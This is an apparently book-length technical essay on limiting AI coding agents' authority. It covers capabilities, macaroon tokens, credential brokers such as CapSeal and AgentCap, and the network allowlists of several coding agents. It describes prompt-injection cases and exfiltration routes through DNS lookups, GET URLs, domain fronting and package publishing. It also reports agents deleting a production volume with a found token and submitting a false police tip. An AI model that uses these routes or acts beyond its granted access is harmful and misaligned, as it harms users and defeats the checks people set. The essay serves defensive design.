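The agent's authority to read the file that held the token was ambient in the strict sense, because it only had to name the file. The token's authority was not ambient in that sense, since the agent had to find the token and choose to present it. But once it had, it could delete any volume in the account by typing the volume's identifier. The identifier was just text, like the file names in the `cp` command, and typing the wrong one was enough to reach the production data. If the agent had held a capability for the staging volume alone, the same wrong guess would have been harmless.

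The token was also plain text, so any program that could read the file could use it. Miller and colleagues contrast such keys with the capabilities in systems like KeyKOS, where the operating system stores capabilities separately from ordinary data and a program can't acquire one by reading a file. They also recommend that a program label each key with its purpose on receiving it. A program can't do this with a key it finds without any context. Nothing in the string indicated to the agent that it was for web domains, and Railway's servers had no way to detect this either.

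Crane wrote his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and customers were arriving at rental firms to find their bookings missing. Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab. At the time of the incident, deletions requested through Railway's API took effect immediately, while those made on its website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that the 48-hour delay now applies to both, citing this incident as the reason.

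### From confused deputies to prompt injection

Prompt injection looks a lot like Hardy's story. An outsider who has no access to a company's files gets a program that does have access to act for him. The resemblance suggests an argument:

1. Prompt injection makes an agent a confused deputy.
2. Capabilities prevent confused deputies.
3. So capabilities prevent the harm of prompt injection.

The argument fails because "confused deputy" has a broader meaning in the first line than in the second.

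In the broad sense, a confused deputy is any privileged program that a less privileged party misuses, and a prompt-injected agent clearly qualifies. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C recommends that developers think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A database can keep instructions and data apart, but a model receives a single stretch of text and predicts what comes next. He argues that developers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk with a language model.

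*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent but omits the fact that the user allowed only reading. The finance agent's tool presents a valid credential, and the payment goes through. The payment service can verify who is calling, but it can't detect that the request came from a stranger's email. Hardy's example involved one compiler, whereas here authority passes through several agents and services, and the attacker's request arrives as ordinary content.

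Narrower definitions exclude many injections. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) starts from a set R of pairs, each of which records that someone may access something. An agent acts as a confused deputy when

(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R

An agent is a confused deputy if an employee with no right to see the personnel database asks it for everyone's salary and it uses its own access to provide the list. An agent that leaks customer records because of a line in a package's installation notes is usually not a confused deputy, since the developer who started it was entitled to read the records. *Silent Egress* (2026) makes a similar distinction. In the traditional problem it is unclear which party the deputy is serving, while in prompt injection it is unclear what the agent's one principal wanted.

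Capabilities would have given Hardy's compiler a way to express its two intentions, both of which were correct. Miller remarks in Karp's *Confused deputy* thread (2026) that the attack, despite its name, "has nothing to do with confusing the deputy". Prompt injection, by contrast, changes what the agent is trying to do, and a better way to express its intentions doesn't help if an attacker has supplied them.

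### What capabilities prevent

The claim that capabilities prevent confused deputies is too strong even for conventional software. Karp had started his thread by asking whether anyone had proved it. William Leslie replied that a deputy can always collect its capabilities in a list and let a client choose from it, which brings the problem back. Miller says a deputy is safe if it designates things only by capabilities, but that this restriction is so severe that many normal programs don't meet it. He thinks most of them are safe in practice anyway. Miller, Yee and Shapiro had similarly conceded in *Capability Myths Demolished* that a program can still go wrong if it tries every capability it holds until one works.

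Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, settled the matter with a proof. They built a small formal language in which some code is privileged and an adversary can insert unprivileged code of his choice. In their basic definition, a program is free of confused-deputy attacks if at least one of two conditions holds for every memory location that the adversary would like to change:

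- The location ends up with the same value whatever code the adversary inserts.
- The adversary could have written the final value there himself.

Capabilities stop the attack on Hardy's compiler, because an adversary without access to the billing file can't produce a reference to it. But suppose a privileged program copies a number from a place the adversary can write to into a place he can't. Whatever number he writes ends up in the protected location. He has changed a protected value without designating anything, and the program used only a capability it was supposed to have. In another example, the adversary controls just one true-or-false value, which determines what the program writes.

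Rajani and colleagues also proved that capabilities prevent every such attack if privileged code never holds a capability that the adversary cares about. They concede that this restriction makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

These cases also apply to the failing build. Suppose the agent can send mail only to the release manager, and an attacker has planted a line in a package's notes.

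- If the line asks the agent to mail the log to an outside address, nothing happens, because the agent has no capability for that address. This is Hardy's case.
- If it asks the agent to report that every test passes, the release manager receives a false message through a channel the agent is supposed to use. This is the copied number.
- If the agent can also upload files to the log storage service, the line may get it to upload the customer records there. The attacker has influenced which capability the agent uses, and on what.

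The last case closely resembles Leslie's list. A language model's prompt lists its tools, and any text in the prompt can influence which one the model picks.

Rajani and colleagues propose provenance tracking as a fuller remedy. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that has influenced it and blocks writing the value to a location that requires more trust. The complete version also tracks influence on the program's decisions, and it stops every confused-deputy attack in their language without restricting what programs may contain. It requires more computation, and even a lighter version blocks some harmless programs.

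Provenance tracking is hard to apply to agents because outsiders are supposed to influence much of what an agent does. Even in the compiler example, Rajani and colleagues needed an exemption for legitimate influence, because the bill should depend on the size of the user's program. A coding agent would need that exemption for most of its work. For example, an email about a broken build should reflect the error message that a stranger's package printed. David C recommends a simpler rule, which came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Under this rule, an agent that had read a stranger's installation notes could no longer push its fix.

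The argument's conclusion therefore holds only partly. Capabilities prevent an injection from causing harm when that harm requires something the agent doesn't have. David C tells designers to expect, at worst, the harm an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. A narrower set of tools reduces that worst-case harm but doesn't make the injection less likely to succeed.

### The phishing exercise

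The argument fits the phishing exercise at Anthropic even less well, because the harmful instruction came from the user. The employee had received what looked like an ordinary "can you run this for me?" email with a prompt ready to paste. Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs, but every run used that one prompt, so the count is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed.

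There was no confused deputy by the test of pairs. The employee was entitled to read the credentials and Claude ran with the employee's access, so (user, target) ∈ R. Claude also correctly identified whom it was working for and did what that person had typed. The attacker had deceived the employee. Anthropic comments that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

Capabilities would not have helped if the agent started each session with access to everything the employee could read. They might have helped if each request had to come with the files and destinations it needed, because the employee would then have had to attach a credentials file and a stranger's address to what looked like routine setup. Some people would have noticed that something was wrong, but others would have attached both because the email asked them to. The measures Anthropic favours, blocking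 the outgoing request and putting a boundary around the credentials file, work whether or not anyone notices.

The researchers later shared the working prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the researchers added a distinctive string to the discussion to help them notice if an agent picked it up. If an agent had followed the prompt there, that would have been an ordinary prompt injection, even though the words, the file and the destination were unchanged. A boundary around the credentials would have protected them in both cases.

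### Acting without a second party

The PocketOS case had no attacker. The agent chose the volume, found the token and decided on the deletion, while its user wanted only routine work. It was not a confused deputy by Karp's definition, because nobody else had designated the volume. The definition from Rajani and colleagues gives the same answer almost trivially, because it tests whether an adversary can influence protected values. A program with no adversary passes that test regardless of how much damage it does.

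Hardy's remedy requires whoever designates a target to also supply the authority to use it. This exposes a user who names a file that isn't his. It doesn't catch an agent's misjudged unilateral actions, because the agent designates the target itself and already holds the authority to use it.

Limiting authority still helps, because an agent can't misuse authority it doesn't have. In the *Permity* thread, Miller describes the confused deputy as one of many bugs in which a participant has more authority than anyone intended, and the PocketOS deletion is another. Keeping the agent from reading the file that held the token would have prevented the deletion, as would a token that could change only web domains. Railway's 48-hour delay would have let the deletion go ahead but made it easy to undo.

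Some excess authority is harder to remove. Rob Meijer, another member of the mailing list, compares it to lending someone a car. The borrower can drive his pregnant wife to hospital, as the owner intended, but he can also drive the car into a canal, and the owner cannot allow only the first. An agent allowed to delete staging volumes can delete one that a colleague still needs, and an agent allowed to write to the release manager can tell her something false. The model that sent the false murder tip in Philadelphia did not need to find a token either, because Anthropic's test already included a web tool that could submit forms.

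## Capabilities: granting, narrowing and withdrawing authority

Excess authority is easier to avoid in a system where a program starts with no access and receives each piece of it separately. Dennis and Van Horn proposed such a system in 1966, and Miller and Shapiro call their idealised version the object-capability model. In this model, a program consists of objects, each made of code and private state. Objects affect one another only by sending messages, and an object can send a message only along a reference it already holds. It can't forge a reference or take one from another object's private state.

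### How an object gets access

An object can come to hold a reference in four ways:

- Initial conditions: it held the reference when the system started.
- Creation: an object that creates another receives the only reference to it.
- Endowment: the creator gives the new object some of its own references.
- Introduction: an object that holds references to two others sends one of them a message containing a reference to the other.

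In each case the access comes from something that already had it, or arises when an object is created. Miller and Shapiro summarise this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Two groups of objects with no path between them can never become connected, because no object has access to both.

In the build example, a launcher program could create the agent and give it four references, one each to the package registry, the branch, the log storage service and the release manager's inbox. The agent can then write to a customer only if one of those four objects passes it another reference. To find out whether that could happen, an analyst can read four small programs and ignore what the language model might decide. Outbound channels fit the capability model because an object can affect the outside world only by sending a message to an output device it can access.

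Plain data is exempt from these rules. Any object that can compute a number may have it, and Miller and Shapiro point out that this applies to a private key as much as to the number 3. This is harmless within the model, because data provides only information, never access. But online services give access to callers that present certain strings, which causes many of the problems described below.

Ambient authority also breaks capability rules, so a capability design for a coding agent has to start with a sandbox that removes that authority, then add a few references to programs outside the sandbox.

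### Narrowing a channel

The simplest way to attenuate a capability is to put a small object in front of it:

```
def make_release_mailer(mail):
    def send(body):
        mail.send(to = "release-manager", body = body)
    return send
```

The launcher runs this with the company's full mail service and gives the agent only `send`. Miller and Shapiro call such an object a filtering facet. Facets can also be stacked. A second wrapper could take `send` and allow only one call, without its author needing to know how the first wrapper works. The agent can also wrap a reference in this way before handing it to another agent.

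All of this works only if the agent cannot get `mail` out of `send`. In ordinary Python, code in the same process can inspect a function and extract the objects it uses, so a facet that enforces its limits has to run outside the agent's process. Miller and Shapiro describe a Unix version, in which a separate process reads requests from a socket and carries out the permitted ones using its own access.

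### Withdrawing access

To make access revocable, a launcher can put a forwarding object between the agent and the target and keep the switch for itself. Redell published this design in 1974:

```
def make_revocable(target):
    def forward(message):
        if target is None: refuse
        return target(message)
    def revoke():
        target = None
    return forward, revoke
```

The agent receives `forward`, which behaves like the target until the launcher calls `revoke`. After that the agent still holds `forward`, but calling it does nothing. If the agent has passed `forward` to other agents, they lose access at the same moment.

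According to Miller and Shapiro, this kind of revocation works only if the target never hands out a direct reference to itself. Suppose the log storage service answers each upload with a link that accepts further uploads. An agent that saved the link could keep uploading after the launcher revoked its access.

Revocation also affects only future messages. By Crane's account, the agent at PocketOS deleted the production volume in nine seconds, so even a person watching and ready to revoke its access would probably have been too late. Expiry times and limits on the number of uses suit a fast agent better because they take effect without anyone having to notice a problem first.

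### Two claims against capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller and colleagues, disputes two claims that security researchers repeated for decades, that capability systems could not take access back and that they could not stop it from spreading. Chander, Dean and Mitchell, for example, wrote in 2001 that with capabilities "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible".

Miller and Shapiro concede that nobody can take a capability away from its holder. But if the agent's capability leads only to a forwarder, the owner can cut off access to the log service by disabling the forwarder. They trace the mistaken belief that capabilities can't be revoked to an analysis that counts only permissions. The agent only ever had permission to use the forwarder, not the log service, and it keeps that permission after revocation. A count of permissions therefore shows no change, even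 though the agent's authority has shrunk.

In a 1984 paper, Karger and Herbert wanted to give a security officer a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. Such a list would omit anyone who had access through a forwarder. A company that wraps every channel in facets therefore needs to record what each facet leads to, or it will struggle to tell the officer who has access to a compromised channel.

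The second claim concerns confinement, which means keeping a program from passing on information or access. Boebert made the best-known argument for this claim, also in 1984. Suppose there is a secret file, a public file and two programs, only one of which is cleared for secrets. The cleared program may read both files but write only to the secret one. The uncleared program may write to the public file, and it stores its capability for doing so there. When the cleared program reads the public file, it obtains that capability and can then copy secrets into the public file.

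Miller and colleagues reply that the attack fails in nearly all capability systems because these systems, like KeyKOS, keep capabilities separate from data. A program there can delegate access only to an object it can already reach, so a group of objects with no references leading out of it is confined.

Miller and Shapiro apply this to untrusted software. A customer accepts code but no references from the supplier, then starts the program with references she chooses, so it has no connection to its maker. A company could run an installation script from a package registry the same way. Miller and Shapiro's argument leaves out covert channels, in which a program signals through side effects such as its response time.

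Miller and colleagues concede that both claims are true of systems where capabilities work like keys that anyone can copy and give away. Changing the lock shuts out every keyholder, and rules about who may talk to whom don't control where the copies go. The access tokens that coding agents use, including the one at PocketOS, are keys of this kind.

### Tokens that a holder can only weaken

Even a copyable key can support attenuation. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) proposes a token whose holders can add restrictions but can't remove them. The design relies on HMAC, a standard function that produces a short signature from a secret key and a message. Someone without the key can't produce the right signature, and the signature does not reveal the key.

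The service that issues the token signs an identifier with a root key K that only it knows. Whoever adds a condition signs it using the previous signature as the key. For the log upload in the build example, the chain could look like this:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "build-417")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "action = upload")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "resource = logs/build-417")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "uses <= 1")
s4 = HMAC(s3, "time < 18:00")
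```

The log storage service creates the first line and gives the company the identifier and s0, which together grant the company's full authority at the service. The launcher adds the four conditions, then gives the agent the identifier, the conditions in plain text and s4, but none of the earlier signatures.

When the agent uploads the log, the service looks up K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with s4. It then checks each condition against the request. To drop the time limit, the agent would have to present s3, which it never received and can't work out from s4. Changing "uses <= 1" to "uses <= 100" would require s2. The agent can add "time < 20:00", but the earlier deadline still applies because the service requires every condition to hold. It can also add a useful limit, such as a maximum file size, before it passes the token to another agent.

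To enforce the limit on uses, the service has to record how often it has accepted the identifier "build-417", because a signature can't show how many times a token has been used. Counting each token separately would not work, since the agent can derive many tokens from the one it holds and use each once.

A condition can also require proof from a third party. For example, the launcher could require a confirmation from the company's approval server that is valid for only a few minutes. To set this up, the launcher adds two encrypted copies of a new key to the token. The approval server uses one copy to sign its confirmation and the storage service uses the other to check it, so the two services need no prior relationship. The token stops working soon after the approval server stops issuing confirmations, which provides a form of revocation. The storage service can also revoke the token by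 deleting its record of the identifier.

In Birgisson and colleagues' Python prototype, creating a token took 16 microseconds, adding a condition took 55 and verifying a token took 96, so a launcher could easily make a new token for every task. In OAuth, the most widely used system for delegating access online, only the authorisation server can narrow a token (*AIP*, 2026). Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, used macaroons to pass authority along a chain of agents. One agent limits the token to project data, the next limits it to reading, and if a third invents a command to delete the project, the service should refuse it. *CAPMAS* reports that narrowing a token this way is 30 times faster than exchanging it through OAuth.

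Macaroons have two technical drawbacks. Only the issuing service can verify one, because verification requires K and anyone who has K can forge tokens. They are also bearer credentials, so a service accepts them from whoever presents them. More fundamentally, as Veski and colleagues point out, the mechanism can't determine which privileges a request warrants, so someone still had to decide on the limit of one upload before 18:00.

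### A token in the prompt is text

The author of an ordinary program can keep a token in one variable, use it in one line of code, and check that it goes nowhere else. A token in a language model's prompt can't be isolated this way. The model can copy it into an email, a commit or a web address, either because someone asks for it or because it seems to fit there. The conditions on a macaroon don't prevent the copying, but they make the copy less useful, and a condition on the sender's network address could make it useless from any other address.

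Tokens often end up in the prompt without anyone deciding to put them there. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills (packages of instructions and scripts that add functions to an agent) drawn at random from a public marketplace. They searched the code and ran suspicious skills in a sandbox with fake credentials. They found 1,708 credential problems in 520 of the skills (3.1%).

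Of the 1,371 problems that came from carelessness rather than malice, 73.5% involved a script that printed or logged a credential. Programmers often print values while debugging, which does limited damage on their own screens. But agent frameworks feed a script's output back into the prompt, and the model can then repeat the credential to anyone who asks. The 3.1% figure is the share of skills with such flaws and does not measure how often a credential reaches an outsider.

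Leaked credentials are difficult to clean up. Chen and colleagues found that credentials developers had removed from 107 code repositories survived in more than 50 independent copies of them. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages as places where a key pasted into a chat can end up. Most of these exist to keep data, so the only dependable response is to have the service cancel the key.

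### The broker

A broker avoids the problem because the agent never sees the credential. The broker is a trusted program that holds the credential and uses it to perform limited actions for the agent. Anthropic suggests a version for high-security deployments, in which a proxy outside the agent's environment adds the key to each request. In capability terms, the broker is a facet that runs as a separate process. It can also act as Redell's forwarder, since a company can cut off one agent at the broker without changing the key for everyone else.

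Kenney and colleagues tested a broker that their own company, Corvic AI, sells. Code in a sandbox could refer to a GitHub connection by name but did not hold the GitHub token. An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded. The researchers then searched the sandbox's environment variables and common credential files, and sent requests to three outside services that echo back whatever they receive. They did not find the token in the variables, the files or the echoed responses. All 16 checks had the expected security outcome. The test was small and did not cover redirects or a compromised destination.

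A connection to a second service failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request. The failure leaked nothing, but the agent couldn't do its work. A developer may then be tempted to paste the key into the chat.

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats from 1 to 25 by their own judgement, before and after adding the broker. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many privileges fell only from 20 to 15. An agent that can't read a token with write access can still ask the broker to write. Kenney and colleagues call this kind of custody "necessary rather than sufficient". The broker also puts many credentials in one place. In June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for their applications, and advised them to replace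 their credentials.

At PocketOS, a broker would have kept the hosting token out of the file where the agent found it. But if that broker had accepted any request to the hosting provider, the agent could have deleted the same volume without seeing the token.

### CapSeal

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) adds usage limits to a broker that runs on the same machine as the agent. The agent opens a session, then requests a capability, naming the credential and the scope it needs, such as POST requests to one path on one host with a body in a set format. If the company's policy allows this, the broker returns a handle. To act, the agent sends the handle with the content of its request. The broker checks the session, the expiry time, the number of uses and the scope, then adds the credential and sends the request itself. It removes credentials from the response and records the action in a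 log designed to reveal tampering.

The handle is text too, and the model can leak it, but an outsider could do little with it. The broker identifies the calling process through the operating system and accepts the handle only within the session it was issued for. Each call also carries a sequence number, a timestamp and a value that the broker accepts only once, so an eavesdropper can't replay it. As in the fix Hardy wanted for his compiler, each handle stands for one credential and one scope, so the broker doesn't have to infer which of its credentials a request should use.

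CapSeal treats SSH, the standard way to run commands on a remote machine, more strictly. Developers often give a program a socket that signs whatever the program submits, which lets it use an SSH key without reading the key. Jin and colleagues reject this because the agent could use the socket to log in anywhere the key works. Their broker accepts only commands that match an approved template and runs them itself, on a named host whose identity it verifies.

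The threat model covers an attacker who can influence the agent's prompts, retrieved documents and tool descriptions, and who can get the agent to request capabilities and submit crafted requests. It treats the broker and operating system as trusted, and excludes attackers with administrator access to the machine.

The security test compared CapSeal with two baselines that gave the agent its credentials directly. For both web requests and SSH, a script with fixed prompts ran a legitimate task, an attempt to make the agent reveal its key, and an attempt to use the key outside its permitted scope. The published confidence intervals imply about 100 trials of each.

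| Outcome | Baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Web key revealed | 100% | 0% |
| SSH key revealed | 0% | 0% |
| Key used outside its scope | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate task completed | 100% | 100% |

The systems differ only in the first row, which shows that an agent can't reveal a key it doesn't have. That is reassuring about the implementation but unsurprising. The third row provides no evidence that CapSeal's limits on scope work, because no misuse succeeded in the baselines. CapSeal added very little delay. The median web request took 0.31 milliseconds instead of 0.16, and the median SSH command took 7.68 instead of 7.47. In practice, writing the scopes would be a bigger difficulty than the delay.

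### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) also separates proposing an action from authorising it, but does so for every tool call. The model proposes a call and picks a purpose from a fixed list. A policy engine outside the model then decides whether to issue a signed token for that call, and a gateway checks the token before the tool runs. The token specifies the agent, session, action, resource, purpose, expiry time and number of permitted uses. In the paper's sample policy for a banking agent, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once, and the agent can get one only if it already holds a valid token for checking the balance.

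The policy engine can also forbid combinations of actions, such as reading sensitive data and contacting outsiders in the same session. If one agent delegates to another, the second receives a token for the same action and resource, with no more uses and no later expiry than the first agent's token.

These limits on scope do not stop an attack that changes the details of a permitted action. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the agent reads a transaction record containing an instruction to pay someone else. The action, resource and purpose are correct, but the recipient is wrong. AgentCap therefore lets the policy's author mark some arguments as protected. It tracks where the values of these arguments came from and rejects any value that appears only in untrusted content. If the user's request also names the recipient, the payment goes through.

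AgentCap also revokes authority automatically. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after every refused or abnormal call. Two such calls reduce it to 0.39, and the agent loses its tokens for writing. A third reduces it to 0.27, which cuts the agent off entirely. Each normal call closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Under the sample policy, sending money requires a score of at least 0.8, so a new agent that has one call refused would need 79 normal calls to qualify again. Such a lasting penalty is sensible if the refused call was an attack, but coding agents routinely try something, fail and try again. In the 23 variations that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested, the one legitimate request in each trial always succeeded, but that is little evidence of how AgentCap would handle a long session with several honest mistakes.

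The threat model allows an attacker to control retrieved content, tool outputs and messages between agents. It assumes that the policy is correct and that the agent can reach tools only through the gateway. The second assumption is hard to meet for a coding agent, because its shell can run any program that the sandbox permits.

The main test of AgentCap used two public prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo with 949 attacked tasks and InjecAgent with 1,054. Two OpenAI models ran on each benchmark, with and without AgentCap. In the table, an attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's action. The last column gives the share of users' original tasks that the agent still completed.

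| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

Without attacks, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points because it sometimes refused legitimate calls. Progent, a rival system in which a model writes the policy for each task, blocked attacks about as well as AgentCap on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but completed only 59.6% of users' tasks under attack. Its policies often allowed only argument values that the model had predicted.

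Three kinds of attack still succeeded against GPT-4o. Some aimed only to change what the agent told the user, which no check on tools can prevent. Others used a tool argument that the policy did not protect, or planted a value in a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 under the same policies, so part of its result must come from how the model behaved.

These numbers are much better than CapSeal's for judging limits on use, because the unprotected agents carried out many of the attacks. They are still probably optimistic. Each figure comes from a single run, and no attacker adapted to the defence. The policies were fixed before the test and not tailored to the attacks, but they were written from the benchmarks' own tool descriptions and user tasks, with knowledge of the kinds of work the agents would do. A company that uses a coding agent for whatever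 comes up next week has much less information to base its policies on.

Neither test included an agent that misjudged a situation when no attacker was involved. AgentCap's check on arguments could still catch some of these cases. Suppose an agent decides to email a customer about an impossible date of birth and takes the address from the test data. If the policy marked that data as untrusted and protected the recipient field, AgentCap would refuse the email, because the developer never mentioned the customer in the request. But the agent could still paste the customer's record into its message to the release manager, whom the developer did mention. Protecting the message body too would block almost any useful report on a failed build.

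## Web requests: allowing a domain and allowing an action

A coding agent that repairs a build needs the web to download packages. Claude Code, Codex and Copilot control this access mainly with an allowlist, a list of the only domains the agent's commands may contact. The allowlist limits where the agent can send requests but does little to limit what those requests do.

### From a sandboxed command to the internet

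Suppose the agent runs `npm install`, which downloads packages from the npm registry, the main public source of JavaScript packages. With Claude Code's sandbox turned on under Linux, the request takes the following route, according to Anthropic:

1. Claude Code sets environment variables that direct programs to its proxy. The npm program reads them and asks the proxy to connect it to registry.npmjs.org.
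2. A relay program carries this request through a local socket to the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox. A program that ignores the variables and tries to connect by itself gets a network error.
3. The proxy compares the hostname with the denied and allowed domains. It always refuses a denied one.
4. If the host is on neither list, the command waits while Claude Code asks the user. In the most permissive mode the connection goes through without a prompt. A setting called `strictAllowlist` makes the proxy refuse instead, in every mode.
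5. The proxy looks up the host's numerical address, connects to it and passes encrypted data in both directions.

An approval can cover much more than the request that prompted it. If the user answers "Yes", every later sandboxed command in that session can reach the domain, including a script inside a package that npm has just installed. "Yes, and don't ask again" extends this to future sessions. Claude Code works differently in auto mode, where a second model reviews the agent's actions. Claude attaches a list of hosts to each command, and an approval lets only that command reach those hosts, and only while it runs. This is closer to a capability, because the access is tied to the command that needs it.

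The domain list, like the rest of the sandbox, doesn't cover the built-in WebFetch tool, MCP servers, or hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs automatically at set points. However, a rule that allows WebFetch to read a domain also opens that domain to shell commands. Users can also exempt commands that don't work inside the sandbox. On macOS, for example, git cannot push over SSH through the proxy. Anthropic suggests switching to HTTPS or, failing that, exempting git's network commands, which can then reach any host.

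### Why the proxy should look up names

To contact a site by name, a program first looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). A sandbox that blocked web connections but let commands do their own lookups would still let them send data out. A command could look up `mfzwizdb.attacker.example`, where `mfzwizdb` is encoded data. The lookup reaches the name server for attacker.example, where the attacker can read it in the log. The command never connects to the site, so a check on connections would not catch it. A full name can have up to 253 characters, enough for over 100 bytes of data, and a command can make thousands of lookups.

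Claude Code closes this route by having commands give the proxy a domain name instead of an address. The proxy looks up the name only after checking that the allowlist permits it. Commands can't send lookups themselves because the sandbox blocks UDP, the protocol that carries most lookups.

The proxy can also check the address a domain name resolves to. Whoever controls a domain can point it at an address inside the user's own network, or at 169.254.169.254, where many cloud servers give credentials to the programs running on them. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy has refused to connect to allowed names that resolve only to local addresses such as 169.254.169.254, though it still connects to private intranet addresses. Codex blocks names that resolve to any non-public address, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that this check reduces the risk without eliminating it.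 The name may resolve to a public address during the check and to a private one when the proxy connects, which is called DNS rebinding. To prevent this completely, the proxy would have to connect to the exact address it had checked.

### Codex and Copilot

On a developer's own machine, Codex starts with network access off. Under its older sandbox settings, turning access on lets commands reach the whole internet unless the user also turns on the proxy, a separate setting that is off by default. With the proxy on, commands can reach an outside host only after the user adds a rule allowing it. A rule can name a single host or all of a domain's subdomains, and a rule that denies a host overrides any that allow it.

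In Codex cloud, which runs on OpenAI's servers, a setup script with full internet access installs packages, and then the agent works offline by default. OpenAI removes any secrets configured for the environment before the agent starts. Installing packages first works well when the developer knows in advance which ones the task needs, but in the build example, finding the missing package is part of the agent's task.

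A user who gives the cloud agent internet access can choose a preset list of domains for common dependencies. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists 71 domains in the preset, including github.com, google.com and azure.com. The user can also restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the HTTP methods meant for reading.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent runs inside GitHub's automation service behind a firewall that is on by default. GitHub supplies a recommended allowlist of package registries, container registries and similar hosts. A company can add a domain, which also allows all its subdomains, or a narrower URL rule. For example, a rule for `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/` allows that folder and everything below it but not `project-2`. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request, showing the reviewer the blocked address and the command that made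 the request. Since April 2026, administrators have been able to set the firewall for every repository at once and prevent additions to individual repositories' allowlists (GitHub, *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). By default, each repository still has its own firewall settings.

| | Claude Code | Codex, local | Codex cloud | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
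| Default web access for commands | Unrestricted; with the sandbox on, only approved hosts | None | None after setup | Recommended allowlist |
| Destination rules | Host, optionally a port | Host or subdomains | Domain | Domain or URL path |
| Built-in limit on methods | None | Optional | Optional | None documented |
| Outside these rules | Web tools, MCP servers, hooks | Connectors, MCP servers, browser tools | Setup scripts | MCP servers, setup steps |

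Copilot's built-in connector to GitHub is an MCP server, so the firewall does not apply to it. GitHub instead limits the connector by giving it a token that, by default, can only read the current repository. A domain rule could not set this limit, because all repositories on GitHub share the same domain.

### What a domain rule grants

Putting a domain on an allowlist permits every function the site offers, under any account. The npm registry uses the same host for downloading and publishing packages, so a developer who allows registry.npmjs.org to let the agent install packages also lets it publish them. The agent would need a publishing token, but an attacker can include one for his own account in a prompt injection. The agent could then publish the customer records in a package under the attacker's name, and the proxy would log a connection to an approved host. A security researcher showed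 that Anthropic's Files API could leak data in much the same way.

Allowing a broad site is riskier. Suppose the allowlist includes github.com, and a package's maintainers innocently ask for failure logs as GitHub issues. An agent that finds the access token in the repository could then publish customer records on a public page at a domain the developer approved. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains such as github.com can create paths for data to leave.

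The preset list for Codex cloud probably includes sites that strangers control. It lists npmjs.org but not registry.npmjs.org, which npm needs to work, so an entry presumably covers subdomains. If so, azure.com covers the addresses under cloudapp.azure.com, which Microsoft gives to servers that anyone with a credit card can rent.

A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic also has to rely on the hostname the command gives it. Some large hosting networks serve many sites from the same machines. A command can request an allowed site on such a network, then name a different site inside the encrypted connection, where the proxy can't read it. Anthropic acknowledges that this technique, called domain fronting, could let sandboxed code reach hosts outside the allowlist.

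Still, a short allowlist blocks many unwanted requests. The police tip form in Philadelphia was on a randomly chosen website, which a list of package registries would not include.

### How a read-only request sends data

A GET request asks for a page, but its address can contain any text. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who gets a model to load an address ending in `collect?data=` followed by private text, which the attacker then reads in the server's log. This works even if the page is blank, and the user may never notice the request, because a program may load the address in the background as an image or a link preview.

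The capacity is easy to work out. Base64, a common encoding, writes data with 64 different characters, so each character carries six bits. An address of 2,000 characters can carry

2,000 × 6 / 8 = 1,500 bytes

minus a little for the hostname. This is ample for an access token or a few customer records, and a hundred such requests could carry 150 kilobytes. The limit is often higher. According to IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a proposal from the internet's main standards body, the HTTP standard recommends supporting addresses of at least 8,000 bytes, which could carry about 6,000 bytes of data.

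QUERY is a reason to list permitted methods by name, because a rule that allowed all "safe" methods would include it. It counts as safe because it should not change anything on the server, but it carries a request body, which can hold far more data than a URL. http.dev's *HTTP Methods* reports that QUERY became a Proposed Standard in June 2026. Codex cloud's list of three permitted methods does not include it.

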